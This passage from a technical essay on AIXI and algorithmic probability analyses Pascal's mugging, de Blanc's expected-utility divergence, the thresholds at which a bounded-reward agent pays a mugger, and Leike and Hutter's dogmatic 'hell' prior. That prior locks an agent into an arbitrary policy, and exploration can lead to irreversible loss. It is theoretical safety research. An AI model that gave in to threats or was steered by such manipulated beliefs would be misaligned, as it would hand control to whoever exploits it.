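Campbell objects that there are several ways to normalise, that they give different results, and that there is no compelling reason to prefer one of them. Lattimore and colleagues agree that Solomonoff's method is not the only one, but find it the most attractive on philosophical and technical grounds. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts normalised M, which is only limit computable, would not also accept a mixture of all the limit-computable measures.

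An agent with normalised probabilities never expects the output to end, so it values the risky policy in the perilous environment at 2, as if every reward were certain to arrive. However we treat the lost probability, the safe policy is worth 1, or −2 after we subtract 3 from every reward.

| Treatment of the loss | Value of risky policy | Better policy | Value after subtracting 3 | Better policy then |
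|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | safe | −1/3 | risky |
| Ignorance, if 0 was a possible reward | 2/3 | safe | −7/3 | safe |
| Ignorance, if only 1 and 2 were possible | 4/3 | risky | −5/3 | risky |
| Normalisation | 2 | risky | −1 | risky |

The subtraction affects the choice only under the death reading. Under the ignorance reading, the subtraction lowers the worst possible reward along with the others. Normalisation leaves no missing probability, so the subtraction applies to every outcome.

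If the danger is real, the normalised agent expects 2 from the risky policy but receives only 2/3 on average. Martin and colleagues proved that if the true environment is computable and never ends, the lost probability goes to zero along AIXI's history. The treatments therefore eventually agree about the actions AIXI takes, but they can still disagree about an action it has never tried, because it has had no chance to rule out the hypotheses that end after that action.

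## Why very large claimed payoffs can outweigh algorithmic improbability

When rewards are 1 or 2, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a trillion hardly affects what an agent does, but it can strongly affect it if the payoff is trillions of trillions of times as large. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. For the threat to be true, our world would have to be a simulation, and the stranger would need a link to someone outside it who can run programs of any finite size. That is extremely improbable, but a short program can describe an enormous number, so the number of victims can grow much faster than Solomonoff's weights shrink.

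Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies living as a believer. A common objection is that there are many possible gods with conflicting demands, so the infinite payoffs cancel out. The mugger's payoffs are finite, so they are harder to dismiss this way.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal values every happy day equally, without limit, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, or 10^18, for the wallet. The expected gain is

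10^18 × 10^−16 − 1 = 99 days,

so Pascal hands it over.

Pascal's mistake, one might think, was to name a probability before he had heard the promise. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a more careful Pascal, who gives a promise of x days the probability

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

His expected gain then stays below a millionth of a day, whatever the mugger offers. An agent that uses algorithmic probability can't choose its probabilities this way, because program length determines them and some enormous values of x have very short programs.

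### A short program for an enormous number

In Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, each operation repeats the previous one. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows give a tower of exponents:

3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.

With a third arrow, 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. The number in the threat is 3↑↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3). One can reach it by starting with 3 and repeatedly replacing the current number with a tower of that many threes. The first replacement gives about 7.6 trillion, the second gives 3↑↑↑3, and replacement number 3↑↑↑3 − 1 gives 3↑↑↑↑3.

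A program for this number needs only a few rules. Let A(k, b) stand for a 3, then k arrows, then b. The rules are

A(1, b) = 3^b

A(k, 1) = 3

A(k, b) = A(k − 1, A(k, b − 1)) for larger k and b,

and the program asks for A(4, 3). Tromp (2026), in *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits*, describes an even shorter program for a larger number. It takes 49 bits in a minimal programming language based on the lambda calculus, and its output exceeds Graham's number. To calculate Graham's number, one starts with n = 4 and replaces n 64 times with the number written as two threes with n arrows between them. The result of the first replacement is 3↑↑↑↑3. Other universal machines can run the program after reading a fixed-length interpreter.

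Suppose the hypothesis that the stranger can carry out the threat takes 1,000 more bits to describe than an ordinary explanation of the stranger's behaviour. Its weight is then lower by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. A payoff of 3↑↑4, a tower of four threes, has about 3.6 trillion digits, and dividing it by 10^301 removes about 301 of them. A difference of a billion bits would remove about 301 million digits, leaving more than 99.99 per cent of them.

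Yudkowsky acknowledges that "magic powers" would need a much longer program than the English phrase suggests, because the program has to include the world outside the simulation and the stranger's connection to it. This extra length makes no practical difference, since reducing the expected number of victims to one would take about log₂(3↑↑↑↑3) extra bits. Taking the logarithm removes only one level from the tower of exponents and multiplies what remains by about 1.58, so the required number of bits is still enormous.

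### Noise or an author

The agent also has to explain why it received the threat. If its input consists of fair coin flips, any particular n-bit message has probability 2^−n, whether it is a threat or gibberish. Yudkowsky's threat has 137 characters, or 1,096 bits at eight bits per character, so its probability under this noise hypothesis is 2^−1096, about 10^−330.

A hypothesis with an English-speaking author can do much better, because English text is fairly predictable. Suppose this hypothesis gives the message a probability of 2^−274, equivalent to two bits per character, and takes 300 bits more to describe than noise. After the message arrives, the odds of an author against noise are

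2^(1096 − 274 − 300) = 2^522,

or about 10^157 to 1. A short fragment would be much weaker evidence. A particular five-character word takes 40 bits, and in a stream of coin flips it starts at about one position in 1.1 trillion. An agent that watches noise for long enough should expect to see such words, but not a coherent threat of 137 characters.

A message can be strong evidence of an author rather than random noise without being evidence that its claims are true. If a fraud and a stranger with real powers are equally likely to send the same message, receiving it does not change the odds between them.

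Bostrom's mugger insists that his word must count at least slightly in favour of his claim. Hiller and Hasan disagree, arguing that someone with almost unlimited powers would be unlikely to ask for Pascal's wallet. If such a being were a thousand times less likely than an ordinary fraud to make the demand, hearing it would divide the odds that the mugger has these powers by a thousand. This seems a reasonable way to treat the claim, but a factor of a thousand corresponds to only about ten extra bits of program length.

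The universal mixture limits how much the penalty can grow with the claimed number, even though frauds have a particular reason to make extravagant claims. One of its hypotheses describes a stranger with real powers and has the exact wording of the threat built into its program. This hypothesis gives the message probability 1, and the wording adds about 1,096 bits to the program, plus a small overhead. Adding another arrow to the number makes the message one character longer, which lengthens the program by only about eight bits but raises the payoff from 3↑↑↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑↑↑3.

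### Paying compared with refusing

Even the probability that the stranger has these powers does not settle the decision. The agent needs to know how much paying would change the probability of the deaths. Let N be the number of lives at stake and c the value of five dollars, measured in the same units. Paying has the higher expected utility if

(p_refuse − p_pay) × N > c,

where p_refuse is the probability that the victims die if the agent refuses, and p_pay is the probability that they die if it pays. If the stranger will kill them in either case, the threat may be entirely real and paying is still pointless.

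Suppose p_refuse is 2.0 × 10^−400 and p_pay is 1.9 × 10^−400. Nobody could distinguish these probabilities in practice, but their difference is 10^−401. If 3↑↑4 lives are at stake, the expected number of lives saved by paying still has about 3.6 trillion digits. Yudkowsky feared that such tiny differences would outweigh everything else in an agent's calculations, including the fate of the Earth.

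This calculation has a definite answer, although most people would reject it. If the agent considers finitely many hypotheses with finite payoffs, every expected utility is finite, and one hypothesis may outweigh all the others. With infinitely many hypotheses, the expected utility may not exist.

The St. Petersburg game shows how an expected value can be infinite. Someone flips a coin until it lands tails, and the player receives 2^n roubles if there were n heads first. The probability of exactly n heads is 2^−(n+1), so each possible n contributes half a rouble to the expected winnings. There is no largest n, so the total is infinite. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal paid a million roubles to play and won four. He also can't use expected value to choose between two games with infinite expectations, even if one always pays twice as much as the other.

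Yudkowsky discussed a variant of the mugging with the mathematician Peter de Blanc in 2006. De Blanc later proved that an agent with Solomonoff-like weights and a suitable unbounded utility function has this second problem with every decision it makes.

### A function that outgrows every computable function

De Blanc's proof uses payoffs that grow faster than any computable function. The best-known example of such growth is the busy beaver function S(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts.

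The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the fifth is 47,176,870, by sorting 181,385,789 machines into those that halt and those that do not. The sixth is larger than 2↑↑↑5, a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

No computable function f can stay above S. If one did, we could decide whether any machine with n states halts by running it for f(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never halt, so this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

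De Blanc's proof uses a function based on programs' outputs instead of their running times. Suppose all programs are numbered from 0 and run on the same fixed input. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the programs from 0 to j prints before halting. De Blanc shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If it did not, some computable function would be at least as large as B from some point on, and adding a large enough constant would give a computable function F that is larger than B everywhere. By a standard theorem of Stephen Kleene, one can write a program that works out its own number p in the list, prints F(p) and halts. B(p) would then be at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F is always larger than B.

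### Infinitely many terms of at least 1

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) begins with an environment that works like an unknown function. The agent enters a whole number and gets another one back. It has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. Its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results so far, and its utility depends on the number it gets back. To find the expected utility of k, multiply each hypothesis's weight by the utility of the output it predicts for k, then add up the results over all hypotheses.

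De Blanc makes two further assumptions. The first is that a positive lower limit on the weight of each computable hypothesis can be computed from a program for it. Weights of 2^−K meet this condition even though K is uncomputable, because the length of any program for a hypothesis gives an upper limit on its complexity K. The second is that the absolute value of the utility is at least as large as some unbounded computable function of the output.

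The proof turns each program n in the list into a hypothesis G(n) that reproduces the results the agent has already seen. For a new input, G(n) runs program n until it prints a number m, then searches for an output whose utility has absolute value at least m. The search always succeeds because the lower bound on the utility's absolute value is a computable, unbounded function. If program n never halts, G(n) gives no output for the new input, and the proof doesn't use that hypothesis.

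The hypothesis G(n) has a computable lower limit on its weight. Let q(j) be the largest reciprocal of this limit for any n up to j, rounded up to a whole number. Since q is computable, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For each of these, take the program that prints B(j). The corresponding hypothesis has a utility of at least B(j) in size and a weight of at least 1/q(j), so its term in the sum is at least

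B(j) × 1/q(j) ≥ 1

in size. Because B grows without limit, no single program can print B(j) for infinitely many j. The sum therefore contains infinitely many separate terms of size 1 or more. A series can converge only if its terms tend to zero, so the expected utility of k does not exist.

Suppose turning an L-bit program into a hypothesis adds 300 bits. The hypothesis then has a weight of about 2^−(L+300), while the largest payoff from an L-bit program eventually outgrows 2^(L+300) and every other computable function of L. In Tromp's language, the payoff is already far larger than 2^(L+300) at L = 49, where his program would give a hypothesis with a weight of about 2^−349 and a payoff above Graham's number.

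### Why no mugger is needed

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that exchanges actions and percepts with its environment forever. The agent's utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of percepts. De Blanc calls this utility computably unbounded from above if a program can examine finite beginnings of sequences and establish arbitrarily large lower bounds on utility that hold however those sequences continue. For example, utility could be the number of happy days the agent has experienced, provided that nothing later can reduce the count.

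Each environment in this proof first prints the percepts that the agent has already received, then a string that guarantees a utility of at least B(j), and then a single percept repeated forever. The environments ignore the agent's actions, so the agent gets the payoff under every policy. As before, infinitely many of these environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility of any policy, so that expected utility is either infinite or undefined. De Blanc proves that it is always undefined if the utility is also computably unbounded from below.

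Conditioning on what the agent has observed does not lower the weight of these environments. Each of them predicted the observed percepts with certainty, so Bayes' rule divides its weight by the overall probability of those percepts, which is at most 1. If the observed history had a probability of 2^−1000, the weight of every deterministic hypothesis consistent with it rises by a factor of 2^1000. Writing the history into the programs takes a fixed number of extra bits, which lowers their weight by a fixed factor, and B eventually outgrows any such factor. A million uneventful days rule out the environments that would have delivered the payoff by then, but leave infinitely many in which it comes later.

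The agent therefore has this problem even before its first percept, when no one has threatened it. A mugger only draws attention to one of the hypotheses. An agent that ignored all threats from strangers would still have to deal with the other environments, which involve no stranger or message.

### Which assumptions matter

De Blanc considers it questionable to define utility on percepts. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends instead of the family and friends themselves. Defining utility this way also means that the theorem doesn't directly cover Yudkowsky's example, in which the agent might never perceive the victims.

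However, de Blanc's proof uses percepts only to construct, for any given m, a hypothesis with a utility of at least m. Such hypotheses should also be easy to construct if utility depends on the number of people, wherever they are, and a program that simulates m people counts as containing them. De Blanc suggests that the argument may extend to some utility functions of this kind, but does not prove it.

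Whether the utility can be unbounded also depends on which percepts are possible. De Blanc allows a percept to be any whole number, so a single percept can report a payoff of any size. Wyeth and Hutter, in their version of AIXI with general utility functions, allow only finitely many actions and percepts and require the utility to be continuous. Together these conditions make the utility bounded, so de Blanc's theorem does not apply. If the utility were unbounded, it would remain unbounded after at least one of the finitely many possible first rounds, then after at least one possible second round, and so on. These rounds would form an infinite history along which later events could always change the utility by an unlimited amount, which continuity rules out.

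If the utility function need not be continuous, the theorem holds with only two possible percepts, 0 and 1. Let the utility be the number of 1s before the first 0, or zero if no 0 ever arrives. A program that reads a million 1s followed by a 0 can verify that the utility is a million, and there is no limit to how many 1s may come first. The function is not continuous because its value rises as the run of 1s gets longer but is zero for an endless run.

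The theorem also requires the unboundedness to be computable. De Blanc gives the example of a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence. This utility is unbounded but has a finite expected value. It doesn't meet the requirement because no program can certify arbitrarily high complexities, for the same reason that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

De Blanc's example works with the sample prior in his paper, which gives program number i a weight of 2^−i. If the agent follows a computable policy, the number i and the policy are enough to describe its percepts, so their complexity is at most about 2 log₂ i + c, where c is a constant. Program number 1,000 therefore contributes at most about (20 + c) × 2^−1000. The contributions of all the programs have a finite sum.

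The example fails with the more usual weights of 2^−K. Tadaki (2008) proved in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* that the sum of K(s) × 2^−K(s) over all finite strings s is infinite. If the sum were finite, dividing each term by the total would give a lower semicomputable set of probabilities. Every such set is bounded by a constant times 2^−K(s), but these probabilities would exceed 2^−K(s) by a factor that grows with K(s). The result applies to an agent because some environments print a self-delimiting code for s and then zeros forever. Their weights and the complexities of their percepts match those of s up to constants, so the expected utility is infinite.

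Tadaki's theorem also covers functions that grow much more slowly than K, such as log K. An uncomputable utility can therefore fall outside de Blanc's theorem, but whether its expected value is finite depends on how much probability the prior gives to complex hypotheses.

The proof also depends on the agent considering every computable environment. De Blanc mentions that a smaller set of hypotheses is one way to avoid the problem, and that perhaps the simplest is a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges.

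### Whether opposite threats cancel

One reply to the mugging is that paying might be just as dangerous as refusing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" could also lead to vast suffering if whoever runs the simulation has strange enough rules. We type it anyway because we have no reason to think typing it is more dangerous than not typing it. Another commenter answered that the mugger has given us a reason, since people keep their word more often than they would by chance. Others doubted that this applies to a being from outside the simulation, or to anyone with such an obvious motive to lie.

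Hiller and Hasan develop the reply into a "many muggers" defence, modelled on the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. The mugger has drawn Pascal's attention to a remote benefit of paying, but refusing has equally remote benefits that nobody has mentioned. For example, another stranger might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused. If Pascal can match the possibilities on the two sides one for one, with equal probabilities and payoffs, he can ignore them all. Hiller and Hasan don't extend this to every small risk. Moving away from a mugger who might knock him out makes Pascal safer, so those possibilities don't match.

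This is a sensible defence for a person, who has no exact probabilities for such things and may have no reason to favour either side. Hiller and Hasan concede that perhaps Pascal should accept the offer if the totals differed. But algorithmic probability assigns exact weights, and nothing in the theory makes the totals equal.

Suppose two 1,000-bit programs cancel exactly. Under one, 3↑↑4 people die if the agent refuses to pay, and under the other, the same number die if the agent pays. Now add a single million-bit program under which they die only if the agent refuses. Its weight is about 10^−301,030, but its weight multiplied by 3↑↑4 still has about 3.6 trillion digits. The cancellation would therefore have to be exact across programs of every relevant length, and stay exact after each new percept changed the weights.

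The threat probably makes harm from refusing more likely than equal harm from paying. A program that carries out the threat as written seems simpler than one that reads it and does the opposite, which needs an extra instruction. But one can design a universal machine on which the reverse is true, and many other programs also affect the expected utility of paying. An agent might therefore refuse to pay because of some equally far-fetched danger in paying. The many-muggers defence gives a good reason to doubt that expected utility favours paying, but it doesn't stop remote possibilities from determining the choice.

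Comparing policies by the difference in their utilities in each environment also doesn't avoid the divergence in de Blanc's theorem. The environments in his proof give the same payoff whatever the agent does, so they cancel when the agent compares two policies. But a small change to the proof covers environments that give their payoff if the agent's next action is to refuse, and others that give it only if the agent pays. The series for the difference between the two policies then has infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1, so it doesn't converge.

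No ordering of these terms makes the series converge. One could combine them in pairs before adding, but the answer would depend on the pairing. In the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, pairing the terms from the beginning gives (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0, while pairing them from the second term gives 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1. Algorithmic probability assigns weights to the hypotheses but doesn't specify how to pair them.

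## How AIXI responds to a mugger when rewards are bounded

De Blanc's series diverges because a short program can promise a payoff of any size. AIXI's hypotheses can't do this. Every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount weights have a finite sum, so even an environment that pays 1 in every round forever has a finite value. If one point is a reward of 1 in the current round, geometric discounting with γ = 0.99 limits the total to

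1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points.

A hypothesis with probability p therefore adds at most 100p points to a policy's expected value. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so the sum over all hypotheses converges and never exceeds 100. Sufficiently complex hypotheses are also negligible as a group. If all those beyond a certain complexity have a combined probability of 2^−20, they can change a policy's expected value by at most about 0.0001 points.

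The size of the number in the threat also stops mattering, because AIXI maximizes its own rewards and doesn't count victims. A threat to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people affects its choice only through hypotheses that connect the threat to those rewards. The worst these hypotheses can predict is a reward of 0 in every later round, and a larger number of victims can't make that worse.

Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, met this problem in practice when programming two surprise-seeking agents, whose planner needs to know the range of possible utilities. The square utility always lies between −1 and 0, but the Shannon utility grows without limit as percepts become less probable, so Aslanides imposed a maximum of 1,000 bits. If the maximum is too low, the agent seeks ever less probable percepts. If it is too high, the planner barely distinguishes good plans from bad ones. When the agents had to learn the layout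 of a maze, the square-utility agent explored about 87 per cent of it in 200 steps and the Shannon-utility agent about 73 per cent. Aslanides attributes the gap to the difficulty of setting the maximum.

### The probability at which AIXI pays

Suppose AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 in every round, which is worth 50 points at γ = 0.99. A stranger promises a reward of 1 in every round from now on in return for a single payment that costs 0.01 points. The promise is worth at most 50 extra points. If d is the amount by which paying raises the probability of getting them, AIXI pays only if

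50 × d > 0.01,

which means that d must exceed 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000. A threat to reduce all future rewards to 0 has the same threshold, since it also puts 50 points at stake.

The two thresholds differ if the agent expects more or less than 0.5 per round. An agent that expects 0.99 can gain only 1 point from a promise but lose 99 to a threat, so it accepts the promise only if d is above 1 in 100 but gives in to the threat if d is above about 1 in 10,000.

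The threshold is lower if AIXI is more patient. With γ = 1 − 10^−9, the maximum total is a billion points, so the stranger can offer or threaten to take away 500 million. AIXI then pays if d is above 0.01/500,000,000, or 2 in 100 billion. This degree of patience is not absurd, because at one round per second, 99 per cent of the discount weight falls within the next 146 years.

The first threshold corresponds to a program-length penalty of about 12 bits, and the second to about 36. Making the agent ten times as patient allows the mugger's story to be only 3.3 bits more complicated before the agent refuses to pay. If the story needs 1,000 more bits than an ordinary explanation, and this difference sets its probability, the agent would pay only if its total discount weight reached about 2 × 10^299 rounds.

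Even when the discount weights have a finite sum, the threshold can fall over time. Suppose the weight of round k is 1/k². By round t, the remaining weights add up to about 1/t, while the current round has a weight of 1/t², so the future is worth about t current rounds. The threshold is then about 0.02/t, which means the agent becomes easier to mug as it gets older. The threshold falls from 2 in 10,000 at round 100 to 2 in 100 million at round one million.

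### What the agent learns from repeated claims

An agent that hears many such promises can learn how often they come true. Suppose it pays every time and never gets anything. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the next promise is genuine is 1/(n + 2) after n broken promises. With γ = 0.99, the agent stops paying after about 5,000 broken promises. By then it has spent about 50 points before discounting, which is as much as any single promise could have brought. The agent with γ = 1 − 10^−9 stops after about 50 billion payments.

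AIXI can learn faster. After n failures, the probability that the next promise will be the first genuine one is about 2^−K(n), as with a break in a row of zeros. For a typical n a little above a million, that probability is about two in a billion. This is far below the less patient agent's threshold but about 90 times the more patient agent's, so a million failures may not be enough to make the more patient agent refuse.

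The agent also has to be in a position to see the failures. It tests a promise by paying and a threat by refusing, so an agent that always gives in to threats learns nothing about whether they are real. Suppose a stranger returns in every round, demands 0.01 each time, and threatens a reward of 0 forever after the first refusal. Let q be the probability that the threat is real. An agent that always pays gets 0.49 per round. An agent that refuses gets 0.5 per round with probability 1 − q, and otherwise nothing, so refusing is better if

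0.5 × (1 − q) > 0.49,

or q below 0.02. This threshold is a hundred times as high as the one for a single demand at γ = 0.99, because the agent would have to keep paying. It also doesn't depend on the discount factor, since the payments continue for as long as the threatened loss would.

If q is 0.03, the agent pays in every round forever and q never changes, just as the card player who always guesses blue never learns about red. The agent would save only 0.01 per round by discovering that the threat is empty, which is too little to justify a 3 per cent risk of losing everything.

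Experience gives even less protection against a single threat of a new kind. One hypothesis is that all threats are empty, and another is that all are empty except those involving a world outside the simulation. Both predict that ordinary threats will not be carried out, so a long record of empty ones leaves the odds between the hypotheses unchanged. If the exception takes 30 extra bits to describe, these odds stay at about one in a billion, which is below the first agent's threshold but nearly 50 times the second's. If the threat is real and irreversible, the agent cannot later benefit from what it learns by refusing. A surviving agent's record also leaves out any threat to destroy it that was carried out.

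### A prior that punishes every deviation

So far the threat has come from a stranger, but it can also come from the prior itself. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed such a prior, which they call the dogmatic prior. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. They prove the following theorem.

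Let π be any computable policy, ξ any universal mixture and ε any positive number. Then there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that, for every history h that is consistent with π and has V_ξ^π(h) > ε, the action π(h) is the only optimal action under ξ′.

Here V_ξ^π(h) is the expected value, under ξ, of continuing to follow π, normalised to a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI with the prior ξ′ follows π until this value becomes very low.

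The proof uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. At the first deviation, ν switches permanently to a blank observation and a reward of 0, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". Since ξ is lower semicomputable and a program can check whether each action agrees with π, ν is lower semicomputable too and belongs to AIXI's class of hypotheses. The new mixture is

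ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

It is universal because it contains a fixed share of ξ.

If ε = 0.01, the posterior weight of ν is 1/1.01, or about 0.990, and the weight of ξ is about 0.0099. These weights stay fixed as long as AIXI follows π, because ν and ξ give the percepts the same probability on any history consistent with π. Following π has the same value under both, which is above 0.01 by assumption. Deviating has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most 0.0099. AIXI therefore follows π. The proof needs the upper limit on rewards, because otherwise deviating might bring a large enough reward under ξ to outweigh the threat.

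If π is the policy of giving strangers whatever they ask for, AIXI with this prior gives in to every mugger, even one who has no powers and makes no threat. If the agent could otherwise get 0.5 per round, muggers can take 0.48 of it in every round, because the remaining 0.02 is still above ε. "Never pay" is also a computable policy, so another universal prior makes AIXI refuse every demand as long as its expected reward from refusing stays above ε.

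This agent's false belief is about what would happen if it deviated from π, so it barely affects the agent's predictions while it follows π. As long as it does, ξ′ assigns every sequence of percepts 0.505 times the probability that ξ assigns it, so the agent's total log loss is at most one bit higher than under ξ.

Aslanides tried a prior of this kind in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. The agent started in a corner, and its prior assigned a probability close to 1 to the neighbouring tiles being traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. If it waited, it lost 1 point per step. The maze contained no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never collected a reward.

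The problem can also arise in narrower hypothesis classes. In his thesis, Leike adapted the proof to classes that do not contain their own mixture. He gives each environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but sends the agent to hell if it deviates, and the prior gives the twin much more weight than the original. Leike and Hutter name one notable exception, the class of all ergodic Markov decision processes, when the agent's effective planning horizon grows without limit. In these environments, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and no action permanently cuts the agent off from any state. The agent can therefore recover from every mistake, so there is no hell, and the Bayes-optimal policy's value converges to the best possible.

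Meulemans and colleagues extended the result to several agents in 2025. They proved that, for any true environment and any set of deterministic policies, the agents can have beliefs that make each policy a best response and are never contradicted by what the agents see. For example, two agents could pay each other tribute in every round because each is convinced that stopping would bring permanent ruin, even if neither would retaliate. The researchers contrast this with repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see every move. In those games, ordinary agents whose beliefs fit the evidence play as they would in some Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone. This is no longer guaranteed when agents are also uncertain about the rewards and see only part of what happens.

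### Which universal machines are natural

A change of universal machine affects prediction much less than it affects action. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained to approximate the universal mixture for one machine and tested on data weighted according to another. The predictor's average guarantee keeps the same form, with constants that depend only on the two machines, not on the environment or the number of predictions. These constants can be large. If complexities on the two machines differ by up to 10 bits, the bound may multiply the original approximation error by 4^10, or about a million. Leike and Hutter conclude that no comparable invariance theorem is possible for AIXI's actions.

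Suppose an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right. This policy earns one third of a point per round on average, while random guessing would earn one half. An agent that counts only the current reward is an exception. It predicts well whichever universal machine defines its prior, because threats about later rounds don't affect it.

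The result also weakens the claim that AIXI is optimal. AIXI gets the highest average reward across environments when they are weighted by the universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that the same average serves as a measure of intelligence, called the Legg–Hutter score. But the weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the weights come from another. With a suitable machine, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

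One reply is to count a statement as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) does this for its own theory, which uses algorithmic probability. The rule works for many results about prediction, but it does not settle whether AIXI pays the mugger, because AIXI pays under some universal machines and refuses under others.

Another reply is that a natural machine would not give so much weight to an environment that punishes every departure from one arbitrary policy. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, an obvious common choice that keeps the constants in the theorems small. The exact choice should then matter little. The proposal is about prediction, but such a machine would presumably have no dogma built in.

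Requiring two machines to imitate each other with short programs is not enough to exclude dogmatic ones. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, the dogmatic machine can imitate the original after reading about log₂(1/ε) bits, which is only 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The original needs at most

K(U) + K(π) + K(ε)

bits, plus a constant, to imitate the dogmatic machine. This is also small if the policy is as simple as "do nothing" or "always pay". The requirement excludes complicated dogmas more effectively than simple ones. It also presupposes a natural reference machine to compare the others with. Markus Müller tried to avoid this in 2010 by looking for a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they imitate one another, but no such distribution exists.

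Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. Young proved that mixing the priors of all universal machines, with weights that can vary, gives exactly the original class of priors. That class still includes dogmatic priors, so whoever sets the weights has to rule them out.

The appeal to natural machines is still a good answer for an agent of moderate patience. Every universal mixture contains the environment ν for every computable π, but a natural machine should give it a weight of only about 2^−K(ν). If ν takes 50 more bits to describe than an ordinary environment, the odds that the threat of hell is real are about 2^−50, far below the threshold of 2 in 10,000. Those odds would justify a payment of 0.01 only if the agent's total discount weight exceeded about 2 × 10^13 rounds. A natural machine should also give some weight to environments that punish paying, which further reduces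 the difference in value between paying and refusing. For an extremely patient agent, the decision again depends on small differences between far-fetched hypotheses.

Extra exploration can free the agent from a dogmatic prior, whichever universal machine defines it. BayesExp keeps testing neglected actions, so it eventually refuses to pay. If the threat was empty, it discovers this and keeps its money. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. If the threat was real, the agent gets 0 forever. It still meets BayesExp's standard of long-run optimality, because that standard compares its value with the best it can still achieve, which is now also 0.

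## Proposed remedies when utility is unbounded

AIXI's bounded rewards protect it from de Blanc's divergence, but an agent that values each additional life as much as the last has no such protection. It could bound its utility, assign less probability to hypotheses with vast payoffs, or replace expected utility with another decision rule. It could also accept that a tiny chance of a vast payoff is worth more than a certain but modest one.

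### An upper limit on utility

Suppose an agent's utility for saving N lives is

u(N) = N / (N + 10^10).

Suppose a bounded utility function values the first life saved at about 10^−10, ten billion lives at one half, and no number of lives at more than 1. If five dollars are worth a thousandth of a life, the agent pays the mugger only if paying raises the probability of the rescue by more than about 10^−13. A claim that takes 1,000 more bits to describe than an ordinary explanation has odds of about 10^−301 relative to that explanation, so the agent refuses. Its expected utility also converges, as de Blanc noted.

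The drawback of bounded utility is that very large stakes almost stop mattering. This agent would rather save a trillion lives for certain than take a 98 per cent chance of saving 3↑↑4. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that bounded utility also rules out the view that creating a happy life is worth the same however many others exist. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) compare two bets on a fair coin. One bet gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. If 10^10 years already bring the agent close enough to the upper bound on its utility, it has to choose the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery.

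Defenders can reply that utility need not measure how good an outcome is. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) explains that the standard axioms require an agent only to maximise the expected value of some increasing function of lives saved. An agent can therefore value every life equally and still be cautious about gambling with lives. Tarsney sees a drawback in this, because the axioms alone don't require us to prefer an even chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51 per cent chance of saving 10. Beckstead and Thomas accept that strong enough risk aversion would explain a limit, but find the necessary degree implausible.

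A limit can also make the agent's choices depend on people it cannot affect. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a trillion happy people live in a distant galaxy, and otherwise the universe is empty. The first of two actions would create any number of people here, but only if the galaxy is inhabited. The second would create a trillion people here with probability 1 in 5,000, and only if the galaxy is empty. Under the formula above, the first action adds at most 0.0001 to expected utility and the second adds 0.0002. The agent chooses the second, although the first is 50 times as likely to succeed and could create far more people.

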